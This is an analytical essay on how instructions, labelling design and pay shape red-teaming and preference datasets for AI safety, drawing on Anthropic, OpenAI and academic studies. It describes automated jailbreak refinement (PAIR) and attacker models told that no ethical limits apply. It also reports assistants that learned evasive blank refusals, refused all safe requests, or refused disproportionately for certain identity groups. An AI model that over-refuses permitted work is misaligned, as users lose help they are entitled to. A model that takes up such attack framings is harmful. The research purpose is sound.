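*LaMDA*'s testers, by contrast, could consult a written section on unsafe utterances and pick a reason for each judgement from a menu. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* finds similarly varied definitions of harm in four widely used adversarial datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, harm is whatever the human raters preferred less. In AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings, it means breaking a model's safety constraints. In BeaverTails, it is linked to successful jailbreaks and unsafe output, and HarmBench uses a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. Attack success rates can't be compared across these datasets, even if the reports all use the word "harmful".

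According to the study, people who build such datasets construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it. This seems right for the borderline material that makes up much of these datasets, but some outputs are dangerous under any definition.

These choices spread when others reuse the data. Researchers built an early automated red-teaming method on the Facebook conversations. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) started from 42,496 human-written attacks and used a language model to generate another 140,335 in imitation of them, over three quarters of the set. The final stage of training added 491,142 more machine-written attacks. If nobody wrote an attack about code or role-play, the model had no example of one to copy.

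### How an instruction rewarded evasion

According to Bai and colleagues, many early versions of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. The researchers traced this partly to how they balanced training and partly to one line in the instructions.

When workers red-teamed a model, they picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. This helped them find weaknesses by following the model further into bad behaviour, but it made the data much less suitable for teaching good behaviour. After the first turn, every new pair of responses followed a reply chosen for being bad. The dataset therefore had few examples of what Bai and colleagues nicknamed "hostage negotiation", in which the model answers a harmful request thoughtfully,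 explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it.

The instruction also favoured blank refusals. If one response to a harmful request is "I can't answer that" and the other discusses why the request is a bad idea, a worker looking for the more harmful response will probably mark the second, because it engages with the subject. The blank refusal then counts as the less harmful response, and a model can easily learn to produce it.

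In early versions of the experiment, the researchers asked workers to choose the less harmful response. Some workers found it confusing to provoke a model into harm while rewarding its good behaviour, and they made mistakes. Asking for the more harmful response caused a problem in what the model learned, even when workers answered correctly. The company partly solved this problem by adding more ordinary, helpful prompts in training.

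Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* said more directly that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. For new comparison tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. In the earlier work, a model trained to be both helpful and harmless had scored much higher on harmlessness than a model trained only to be helpful. Under the new instructions, the gap was much smaller. The harmlessness score of the model trained for both even declined late in training, and the researchers suspected this was because it was becoming increasingly evasive.

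Anthropic changed more than the instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The earlier workers came from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, the new ones came from the vendor Surge AI, and the underlying models had improved. The researchers' explanation fits the direction of the change, but the new workers might also have been less patient with evasive answers.

Hard optimisation against a preference model can produce canned answers whether people or a language model supplied the preferences. The same paper's main method replaced people's harm labels with a language model's judgements under written principles. The resulting assistants were almost never evasive, but those trained too long added stock reassurance to most answers, telling users that they were valued and cared for.

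### An outside audit

Others have trained more than 200 models on HH-RLHF. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) did what they believe was the first external audit of a preference dataset. They read a random tenth of the conversations marked as preferred in the harmlessness data, about 4,200, and sorted them by the model's behaviour.

Only 11.8% of the preferred responses were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question, misunderstanding it or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful because the model answered the harmful request or insulted a minority, but the alternative was even worse.

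Workers were asked to pick the *more* harmful of two responses, and the other was recorded as "preferred". A harmful "preferred" response therefore does not necessarily mean that the worker had poor judgement, because workers could not reject both. They could signal a weak preference, and Anthropic dropped the weakest comparisons, but comparisons with a clear preference between two bad answers stayed in. Most of the failures in the audit came from the models that generated the responses, and the collection method then turned them into examples for later models to imitate.

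The prompts varied just as much. The auditors found requests about violent crime alongside questions about alphabet soup and whether time only flows forward, with nothing to mark which were more serious. They attribute this to the lack of a definition of harm, which Anthropic had deliberately left out in the hope of getting diverse data. Quick, harmless questions are also the easiest way to fill a set of five, which may have encouraged them, though the auditors did not look into pay.

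Agreement on the labels was also poor. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers made the same choice in about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons from the combined helpful and harmless data. If each response wins half of the comparisons, kappa is about 0.26.

To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older language models without extensive prior safety training. They used three versions of the data: the helpful conversations alone, the full dataset, and a version without any prompt that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as religions, nationalities and age groups. They tested the trained models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that look unsafe.

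| Training data | GPT-2: safe prompts refused | GPT-2: unsafe prompts refused | Pythia: safe | Pythia: unsafe | OPT: safe | OPT: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Full dataset | 34% | 61% | 16% | 44% | 26% | 63% |
| Identity terms removed | 23% | 49% | 17% | 39% | 21% | 59% |

The full dataset taught all three models to refuse, but not very selectively. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they also counted some outputs in which a model only apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpful conversations alone. One would expect this from a dataset in which nearly half of the preferred answers are failures.

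The GPT-2 model also refused safe questions about some groups far more often than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of the dataset, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpful half. When safe questions about discrimination differed only in the group named, the model refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older". By repeatedly naming the same groups in their attacks, red-teamers may have taught the model to treat any mention of those groups as a reason to refuse.

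The version without identity terms gives this idea some support, because the models trained on it refused fewer safe questions about almost every group. But the test is imprecise, because removing those prompts also removed safety examples. The GPT-2 model's refusals of unsafe prompts fell by about as much as its refusals of safe ones, and the Pythia model's refusals of safe prompts did not fall overall. The audit is also limited because only one researcher read each conversation, so there is no kappa for its three categories.

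### OpenAI's missing refusals

OpenAI's raters had much more guidance than Anthropic's, but the first assistant trained on their data still refused every safe request in the evaluation. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters who knew the company's content rules and had been labelling similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they collected four responses from a model and scored them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines.

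The cause was a gap in the instructions, which told raters to collect diverse responses but did not specify how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal among the four responses. Only about a third did. The preference model was therefore trained on few low-scoring refusals of safe requests, and about three times as many refusals of unsafe requests, which rightly scored high. As a result, it scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers. The safety comparisons had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the model's training data.

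An auditor checking the scores one at a time could have approved every one. To repair the dataset, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The assistant trained on the repaired data no longer refused everything, but in a human evaluation it still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for an assistant trained only to be helpful and 3% for one trained with the paper's own method, in which a language model checks each answer against written rules.

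Raters filled other gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. When they ranked answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. Mu and colleagues describe auditing raters' work weekly to find such gaps. They also had to explain, with examples, what they meant by "diverse".

This is stronger than most audit evidence because OpenAI changed the data and observed the model change. But nobody tested whether the same raters would have supplied the missing refusals with a better instruction sheet.

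### Several explanations for the same data

An audit starts from finished data, and different working conditions can produce the same patterns in it. Template attacks could come from pay per set, from boredom, or from red-teamers meeting a request for offensive language in the most direct way. Attacks on code may be missing because the instructions didn't mention code or because the red-teamers couldn't write it. When 50 people produce most of a dataset, the pay may have attracted them, or they may have had more free time than the others.

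Nobody has reported whether the hourly Upwork freelancers in the Anthropic release wrote more varied attacks than the Mechanical Turk workers. A researcher could check, because each attack is labeled with an anonymous worker number and the platform. If the freelancers' attacks were more varied, hourly pay would be one possible reason. But there were only 17 freelancers, and they had chosen a different kind of platform, so the difference might reflect who they were as much as how Anthropic paid them. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to assign similar workers at random to different pay or instructions.

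## Experiments on instructions

Researchers have often randomly assigned different instructions to people who label text, but the most detailed experiment on instructions for writing attacks used language models as the red-teamers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first compared the instructions from 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods. People wrote the attacks in 38 of these, and the other 190 were automated.

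The instructions and the exercises around them differed in thirteen ways. Four concerned the text of the instructions: how narrowly it specified the harm, how long it was, whether it gave examples, and whether it defined harm. The other nine were the expertise required, the system under attack, the permitted actions, each participant's role, how attacks were judged, the format of reports, limits on time or queries, whether people worked at the same time, and incentives.

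Red-teaming instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words. Anthropic's 2022 workers had an open brief to make the model behave badly, while other exercises specify one risk area and divide it into subcategories. Two teams testing the same model for the same kind of harm could have instructions with almost nothing in common. This comparison covers only what organisations chose to publish, and some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

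Human red-teamers are often given limits, such as a ban on destructive actions for security professionals. Models acting as red-teamers, however, are commonly told that no legal or ethical constraints apply to them, because their safety training might otherwise stop them from attacking.

### Forty-five instruction sheets

Feffer and colleagues used five real instruction sheets in their experiment, all written for people and ranging from 73 to 373 words. They were Anthropic's 2022 sheet, the sheet for Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, one from a study of stereotypes at the Korean university KAIST, rules for security professionals from the company Gray Swan, and the rules of a public contest linked to the UK AI Security Institute.

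A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each sheet nine times to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The broad versions named only the kind of harm, which was harm to autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. The narrower versions named a subtype of that harm, which was copyright loss, loss of life or self-harm. The specific versions also added a concrete request, such as reproducing a long passage from a particular novel.

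The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 sheets. Most failed at first, so the researchers refined them with an existing method called PAIR, in which the attacking model revises a prompt after seeing how the target responded. They sent the attacks to five target models with public weights. Of 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. A Gemini model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

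Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the sheet included examples and 14.4% without them. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. It was 18.0% for short sheets, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones, although short sheets did better than long ones after the researchers adjusted for the other differences. The researchers suggest that a short sheet leaves the attacking model free to use what it already knows and a long one gives it material for a convincing pretext, while a medium one restricts it without helping much. They illustrated this explanation with a few attacks but did not test it.

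The effect of specificity depended on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Naming a well-known danger may trigger the target model's safeguards. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks from the broad physical-harm sheets succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the two more detailed versions. Feffer and colleagues attribute the difference to strong safeguards against the best-known physical dangers. For autonomy, they think a narrow goal left the attacker with fewer productive ideas.

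But the instructions differed in subject as well as level of detail. A broad autonomy sheet asked for attacks that take decisions away from people, while the narrower one asked for copyright violations. Only the step from narrower to specific instructions kept the same subject. There, success fell by 3.6 percentage points for copyright and 0.6 for loss of life, and rose by 6.7 for self-harm. Each subject had only one specific request, so these changes might reflect how well the targets guard against those three requests more than the effect of specificity in general.

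### Thousands of attacks from five sheets

The researchers chose the kind of harm and the level of detail for each sheet, so those two parts of the study are a true experiment. They kept whatever examples and definitions the original sheets had, and those sheets also differed in many other ways.

Only the Anthropic and UK sheets had examples, and only the Facebook and UK sheets had definitions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time for the sheets with examples and 15.1% for the sheets with definitions. Since the UK sheet belongs to both groups, this gap must come from the other two sheets. If each sheet contributed about the same number of usable attacks, those from the Anthropic sheet succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those from the Facebook sheet. The Facebook sheet's definitions, its instruction to avoid clearly offensive wording, and its 30-word limit on messages could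 each have weakened the attacks.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a stronger, unnamed proprietary model, which rewrote the sheets and wrote the attacks. Length and specificity still had clear effects, but the original analysis no longer found clear effects for examples (*p* = 0.08) or definitions (*p* = 0.18). Both became highly significant once the researchers removed the part of the analysis that allowed for other differences between the five sheets. They removed it because, with so few sheets, it overlaps heavily with the features under study. The overlap is a real problem, but removing that part doesn't solve it, because the analysis then treats thousands of attacks as separate evidence about examples and definitions when only five sheets supply that evidence.

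The proprietary model also served as a sixth target. On this model alone, examples and definitions still mattered, but length had no clear effect.

The size of the effects also depends on which models are compared. Among the original five targets, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. But when they included the much better protected proprietary model, the figure for a change of target rose to about 5.7, so their conclusion holds only for models with similar levels of protection.

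These results apply most directly to automated red-teaming, and people might respond differently. A definition of harm may make an attacking model more cautious because of its safety training, but it could show a new human red-teamer what to aim for. Unlike models, people also have to decide how much effort a task is worth for the pay offered. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are no substitute for studies with people.

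A higher success rate does not mean better coverage either. Suppose one instruction sheet leads to 100 requests for a forged sick note, all disguised as scenes from a play, and 22 succeed. With another sheet, 14 of 100 requests succeed, using seven different disguises. The second sheet reveals more weaknesses and would probably provide better training data, despite its lower success rate. The rate also does not measure severity, since a mildly harmful answer counts the same as a dangerous one.

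### Copied examples

There is better evidence that examples narrow what people write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test items after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the workers' items. These patterns appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the items.

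One of the datasets, Quoref, tests whether a model can work out who or what a passage refers to. Four of the 11 examples in its instructions asked for a name, with wording such as "What is the name". Nearly 60% of the workers' questions did the same, so the workers copied the pattern and used it more often than the instructions did. This also happened in four other datasets. All five had fairly large numbers of examples, so adding more examples is not enough to prevent this if they resemble each other.

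Some patterns may come from the task rather than the instructions, since "how long" is an obvious way to start a question about an event's duration. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. Requests for a name fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. With examples, the students used four distinct patterns for one task and five for the other, compared with ten and nine without.

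This small test is especially useful because it changed the instructions but kept the task the same. It suggests that more than half of the "how long" questions would have appeared anyway, but most of the requests for a name would not. The paper does not explain how the students were divided between the two versions or in what order they saw them, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The copied patterns also affected how well models appeared to perform. For seven of the datasets, the researchers trained models only on items with the dominant pattern, then tested them on new items with and without it. The smaller models scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. On DROP, a test of numerical reasoning whose examples often began with phrases such as "How many yards", the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8.

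Training on the full datasets, including items without the pattern, removed most of this gap. The smaller models then scored 56.4 and 52.4, and the DROP model did slightly better on items without the pattern. The full datasets were also larger, which could explain part of the improvement. Larger models had smaller gaps throughout, but even the larger models were tiny by current standards, so the numbers may not apply to today's assistants.

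When a test set has the same imbalance as the training data, the average score can hide a model's weakness on the less common questions. On Quoref, a smaller model trained on the full dataset scored 86.7 on questions with the copied pattern and 73.1 on the others. The pattern appears in 60% of the test questions, so the average is about 81. If only 8% of real questions had the pattern, as among the students without examples, the average would be about 74.

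Attack datasets carry the same risk. The Facebook classifier, for example, was trained and tested on conversations from the same task. Unlike the question writers, red-teamers can see whether an attack works, so they might drop a copied approach that fails or settle on one that succeeds.

### Models that recognise the writer

Workers also bring their own habits to the examples they write. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language datasets in which a few workers had written most of the examples. They trained BERT, a small language model, on each dataset with and without a code that identified the writer. Adding the code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It raised accuracy by 1.6 or 1.7 points on the other two datasets, although one of those gains could easily have been chance.

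The model could often identify prolific writers from their text alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for recognising each of the five most prolific writers. It did much worse on MNLI, a far larger dataset whose 380 writers shared the work more evenly.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on work by writers who were not in its training data. They held back five groups of less prolific writers from each dataset and compared the results with those on random test sets of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. Results for the other datasets were mixed, and accuracy rose for some groups.

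To check whether new writers had just written harder questions, the researchers held back each prolific writer's work in turn, then moved a small part of it into the training data while keeping the total amount of training data the same. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, apparently because the model had needed examples of that person's style. On MNLI, accuracy changed only slightly, which suggests that difficulty mattered more there.

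About 50 people wrote 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset, so a random split would put the same people's habits into both training and test data. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the two sets. That would detect personal habits, but not a pattern that all the writers took from the same instruction sheet.

### Five ways to label the same tweets

Raters' answers can change even when the definitions they read stay the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 917 people in the United States were randomly assigned to one of five versions of a labelling task. All read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then each labelled up to 50 tweets from the same set of 3,000. The versions differed only in how the questions appeared. Every tweet received three sets of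 labels in each version.

The researchers then trained BERT on the labels from each version and tested it on 750 other tweets, using the labels from all five versions. The table gives the results, with accuracy averaged across the positive and negative labels so that the more common one doesn't dominate.

| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy: offensive | Model accuracy: hate speech |
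|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

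The share of tweets labelled offensive varied across versions by more than seven points, and the share labelled hate speech by nearly seven. Accuracy varied less, by three points for offensive language and about two for hate speech. No version was clearly the best, and models did not do better on labels from the version they had trained on.

Showing both questions on one screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Some raters may have ticked one box and moved on even though both applied. Others may have focused on the difference between the two categories because they saw them together. The experiment could not separate these explanations, partly because the hate speech button always came first.

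Training reduced some of the differences between versions but not others. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Among the four versions with separate questions, agreement on the most common label for offensive language was between 0.70 and 0.74. Agreement among the models trained on those versions was higher, between 0.86 and 0.90. With only three labels per tweet, some of the original disagreement was probably random, and training averaged it out. The model trained on the one-screen version still differed from the others, with agreement between 0.68 and 0.75. One would expect this if the screen had shifted many raters' judgements in the same direction.

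These effects may be larger than in everyday labelling, because the researchers chose many tweets that earlier raters had disagreed about. But borderline cases are where reliable labels matter most for a safety classifier or assistant.

### Which question comes first

Asking about hate speech first seems to make raters find slightly more of it. In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and others, which Kern and colleagues summarise, raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Kern and colleagues later found the same pattern with smaller differences, at 29.6% against 28.2% when the questions alternated and 33.5% against 31.8% when raters answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other.

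The evidence on offensive language is less consistent. In the earlier experiment, raters labelled slightly fewer tweets as offensive when the question about offensive language came first (33.8%) than when it came second (35.4%). In the later study, order made almost no difference when the questions alternated. When raters went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, they labelled 59.0% as offensive on the first pass and 54.4% on the second. Either order or tiredness could explain this last difference, since the second question always came after up to 50 other judgements.

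Replacing people with models does not remove these effects. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. They varied the order and grouping of the questions, whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. A model's labels were very stable when it repeated the same version, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 across different versions. The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and version.

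Some effects ran in opposite directions for people and models. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 points. For the models, asking them together with offensive language first raised that share by nearly 3 points on average. The models also labelled slightly more tweets as hate speech when asked about offensive language first than when asked about hate speech first. A developer who tests a labelling sheet on people therefore cannot assume that it will work the same way for a model.

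Discarding labels with low stated confidence would not solve this, because the models' confidence also changed with the version. All seven models were less confident when they saw six tweets at once. Reiter and colleagues did not train other models on these labels, so it is unknown how much the differences would affect models trained on them.

### Personal views or written rules

A larger choice is whether raters should give their own opinions at all. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call guidelines *descriptive* if they let raters use their own judgement, so that the labels record what different people believe. *Prescriptive* guidelines set out one view in detail for every rater to apply, as when a company wants a model to follow its content policy.

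To compare different instructions, researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgment as the second group with only a short definition.

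| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving their personal views, and over much the same posts. They had apparently filled the gaps in the definition with their own opinions. A developer who defines "harmful" in a sentence or two may therefore still get inconsistent labels.

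The agreement figures imply that raters labelled about a fifth of posts hateful when they gave their own views and about a sixth under the detailed rules. The guidelines mainly increased agreement on which posts were hateful, which the total number of hateful labels would not have shown.

Because people were assigned to groups at random, those given detailed guidelines would probably have disagreed just as much if asked for their own views. Their labels show almost none of that disagreement. A kappa of 0.78 is good evidence that they understood the rules, but not that the rules were right or that the public would accept them.

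When two raters disagree on a descriptive label, the data does not show whether they hold different beliefs or one of them made a mistake. Learning how a whole population would judge a post takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, and Röttger and colleagues note that most datasets have far fewer for each post. Taking a majority vote then discards the minority views that descriptive labels were meant to record.

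They argue that developers should choose one approach openly. Many datasets fall between the two, with instructions too vague to enforce a standard and too few raters to describe a range of opinion. Anthropic's 2022 reviewers were in a similar position, since each decided for themselves what "harmful" meant and only three reviewed each attack.

### The price of agreement

*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) concludes that most hate speech datasets should ideally use prescriptive guidelines, because training a classifier to give yes-or-no answers requires consistent labels. But it notes that even experts applying criminal law can disagree. Detailed rules reduce disagreement without eliminating it, and they can keep some of it out of the data the model learns from.

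In the earlier example, a response contained a word that some raters found funny and others recognised as an insult. Raters giving their own views preferred that response 59% of the time, which put its score about 0.4 above the alternative's. If the guidelines classified the word as a slur whatever the speaker's intention, and 95% of judgements followed them, the response would score about 2.9 below the alternative. The preference model would learn an apparently clear consensus, although nobody's personal opinion had changed.

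That may be what the developer wants. The raters who knew the word as an insult might have been the only ones who understood it, and a good rule would give their knowledge priority over the majority's. But raters will apply a bad rule just as consistently. If the guidelines treat every imitation of an official document as harmful, raters will reject the drama teacher's stage prop, and the assistant may learn to refuse such requests, just as it may when hurried raters all take the same shortcut.

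People can read a written rule and object to it, which they can't do with a private shortcut. Röttger and colleagues count this visibility among the main benefits of prescriptive guidelines. Outsiders benefit only if the developer publishes the guidelines. Inside a company, reviewers can use disagreements to find unclear passages and revise the text, much as OpenAI's researchers did when they audited their raters' work each week.

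Instructions can also narrow the range of attacks that red-teamers write, though the evidence for this comes mainly from examples rather than rules. Parmar and colleagues found that people used fewer patterns when they had examples to follow. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, the instruction sheets with examples had the highest success rates. If both results hold for human red-teamers, a developer who adds examples to get more successful attacks could end up with less varied ones. Detailed definitions of harm might also narrow the range, if red-teamers assume that anything outside the listed categories doesn't count. But a list of categories could remind them of subjects they would otherwise miss, such as the malicious code that was absent from Anthropic's data. None of these experiments compared how many kinds of attack human red-teamers wrote under different definitions.

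Red-teamers and raters don't need the same instructions, because variety is most useful in the attacks and consistency in the labels. A developer could therefore give red-teamers a fairly open brief and raters a detailed one. It could also spread red-teamers across subjects without showing everyone the same examples, as the STAR method does by generating a different assignment for each task.

Detailed guidelines also take longer to use. Röttger and colleagues point out that raters may need training and will need enough time to look things up for each item. Their prescriptive group labelled only 200 short posts. A rater with a demanding quota may stop consulting a long rulebook and fall back on personal judgement, while the developer assumes that the labels still follow the rules.

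## Experiments on pay, quotas and time limits

A vendor can change any one of four working conditions without changing the others: how much workers earn, whether they are paid by the item or by the hour, what happens if they miss a target, and how long they may spend on each item. Discussions of pressure on workers often fail to separate these conditions. A well-paid rater, for example, may still have only twenty seconds for each response.

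Most controlled experiments on pay, quotas and time limits used Amazon's Mechanical Turk and tasks with a right answer, such as finding spelling mistakes. Only a few involved hate speech or questions written to make a model fail.

### How much workers earn

In an experiment published in 2009, Mason and Watts paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. They assigned each person to one of three pay grades without telling them, according to the university magazine The Penn Gazette. Better-paid people did more work but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

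Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay can improve quality. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted typos. Workers who learned after accepting the task that they would get another dollar, however well they did, found 1.3 more typos on average. Offering the dollar only to workers who found 75% of the typos that others found had the same effect and cost less, because not everyone earned it.

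The researchers think workers were protecting themselves against rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject work, and the worker then loses the payment and some reputation. When the instructions guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Higher pay may therefore make workers more careful when they don't know how good their work has to be.

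Extra pay improved results only on tasks where extra effort also improved them. Bonuses helped with proofreading and spotting differences between pictures, two tasks on which people who spent longer did better. They made little or no difference to copying out handwriting, where accuracy was already about 95%, or to transcribing heavily accented speech, where accuracy was 75% and seemed limited by ability. Rating safety data probably includes both kinds of work, since some harms take careful reading to spot and others take expertise.

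Other results conflict. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists studies in which higher pay improved quality, improved it only up to a point, or left it unchanged. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus made no difference by itself. But workers did better on the second of two similar tasks if the bonus had gone up, and worse if it had gone down. A vendor that lowers its pay rates halfway through a project might get worse labels for that reason alone.

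Very low pay gives people a strong reason to hurry, because working faster is one of the few ways to earn more. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) cites a 2018 estimate that the median Mechanical Turk worker earned $1.77 an hour. Hurrying would favour short attacks and reused wording in red-teaming, and whichever answer takes the least reading in rating.

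### Items or hours

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues randomly assigned 356 Mechanical Turk workers to one of three pay schemes, which paid for different things but kept hourly earnings roughly level. Workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked any dip that might be a planet passing in front of it. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers.

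| Basis of pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per mark | 28.0 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 10.1% |
| Per graph | 21.4 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 9.7% |
| Per minute | 34.7 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 14.9% |

Workers paid per graph earned more by moving on quickly, and they were the fastest and missed the most dips. Workers paid per mark earned more by marking more dips. They marked about 40% more per graph than workers paid for their time, and made more mistakes. Mao and colleagues suggest that workers paid per mark may "see" extra dips without any intention to cheat. Raters who earned a bonus for every harmful response they found would face the same temptation, and their mistakes would all lean towards "harmful". *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) warns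 against bonuses of this kind.

Workers paid by the minute were the most accurate but also had the most idle time. At the rates in the experiment, each graph cost about 4.6 cents when workers were paid by the minute and 3.3 cents when they were paid by the piece, so the same budget would have bought 40% more graphs at the piece rate.

Piece rates can also work well when someone checks the results. Mao and colleagues cite a study of the Safelite Glass Corporation, whose workers fit car windscreens. After the company switched from hourly wages to piece rates, productivity rose 44% and workers earned more. Safelite had a policy that discouraged shoddy work. However, a bad windscreen is easier to recognise than an unoriginal attack. A reviewer who checks attacks one at a time may not notice that they all use the same template.

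Many workers in the astronomy experiment stopped early because they doubted the quality of their work, so they were not simply maximising their pay. Some feared rejection, and others worried about giving the researchers bad data.

### Quotas and penalties

Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota, under which workers were paid only after finishing a bundle of tasks. The quota produced better work for less pay. This result need not contradict the advice Anthropic received in 2022 to avoid strict quotas, because "quota" can refer to two different arrangements. A bundle gives people a reason to keep going, since they lose the payment if they stop halfway, but it doesn't set a pace. An hourly throughput target penalizes slow work.

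Anthropic also bundled conversations in sets of five, and red-teamers still used template attacks. Bundling can encourage effort only if each item in the bundle requires effort.

A target can also lower people's ambitions. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for finding at least five typos, and others a bonus for finding at least 25% of the typos that other workers found. Each article had 20 typos, so the two targets were almost identical, but the group with the target of five found 1.9 fewer typos. The reason is unclear, because they read just as far into the article, but they may have thought that five was enough. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. A threat of dismissal might affect people differently from a bonus.

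Penalties for wrong answers are also hard to apply when nobody knows the right answer, so companies may compare workers with each other instead. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating other people's answers. One of the two best schemes punished disagreement, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Each scheme raised the average score by almost half a correct answer over the control group's 2.08.

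This works if most people lean towards the truth, but harm labels are often matters of judgement. In the earlier example, raters preferred the response containing an insult 59% of the time. A rater who is paid for matching a randomly chosen colleague should therefore pick that response every time, even if she recognises the insult, because she will match 59% of the time instead of 41%. If everyone reasoned this way, the recorded preference would rise to 100%, and the data would no longer show the objections of raters who knew the word.

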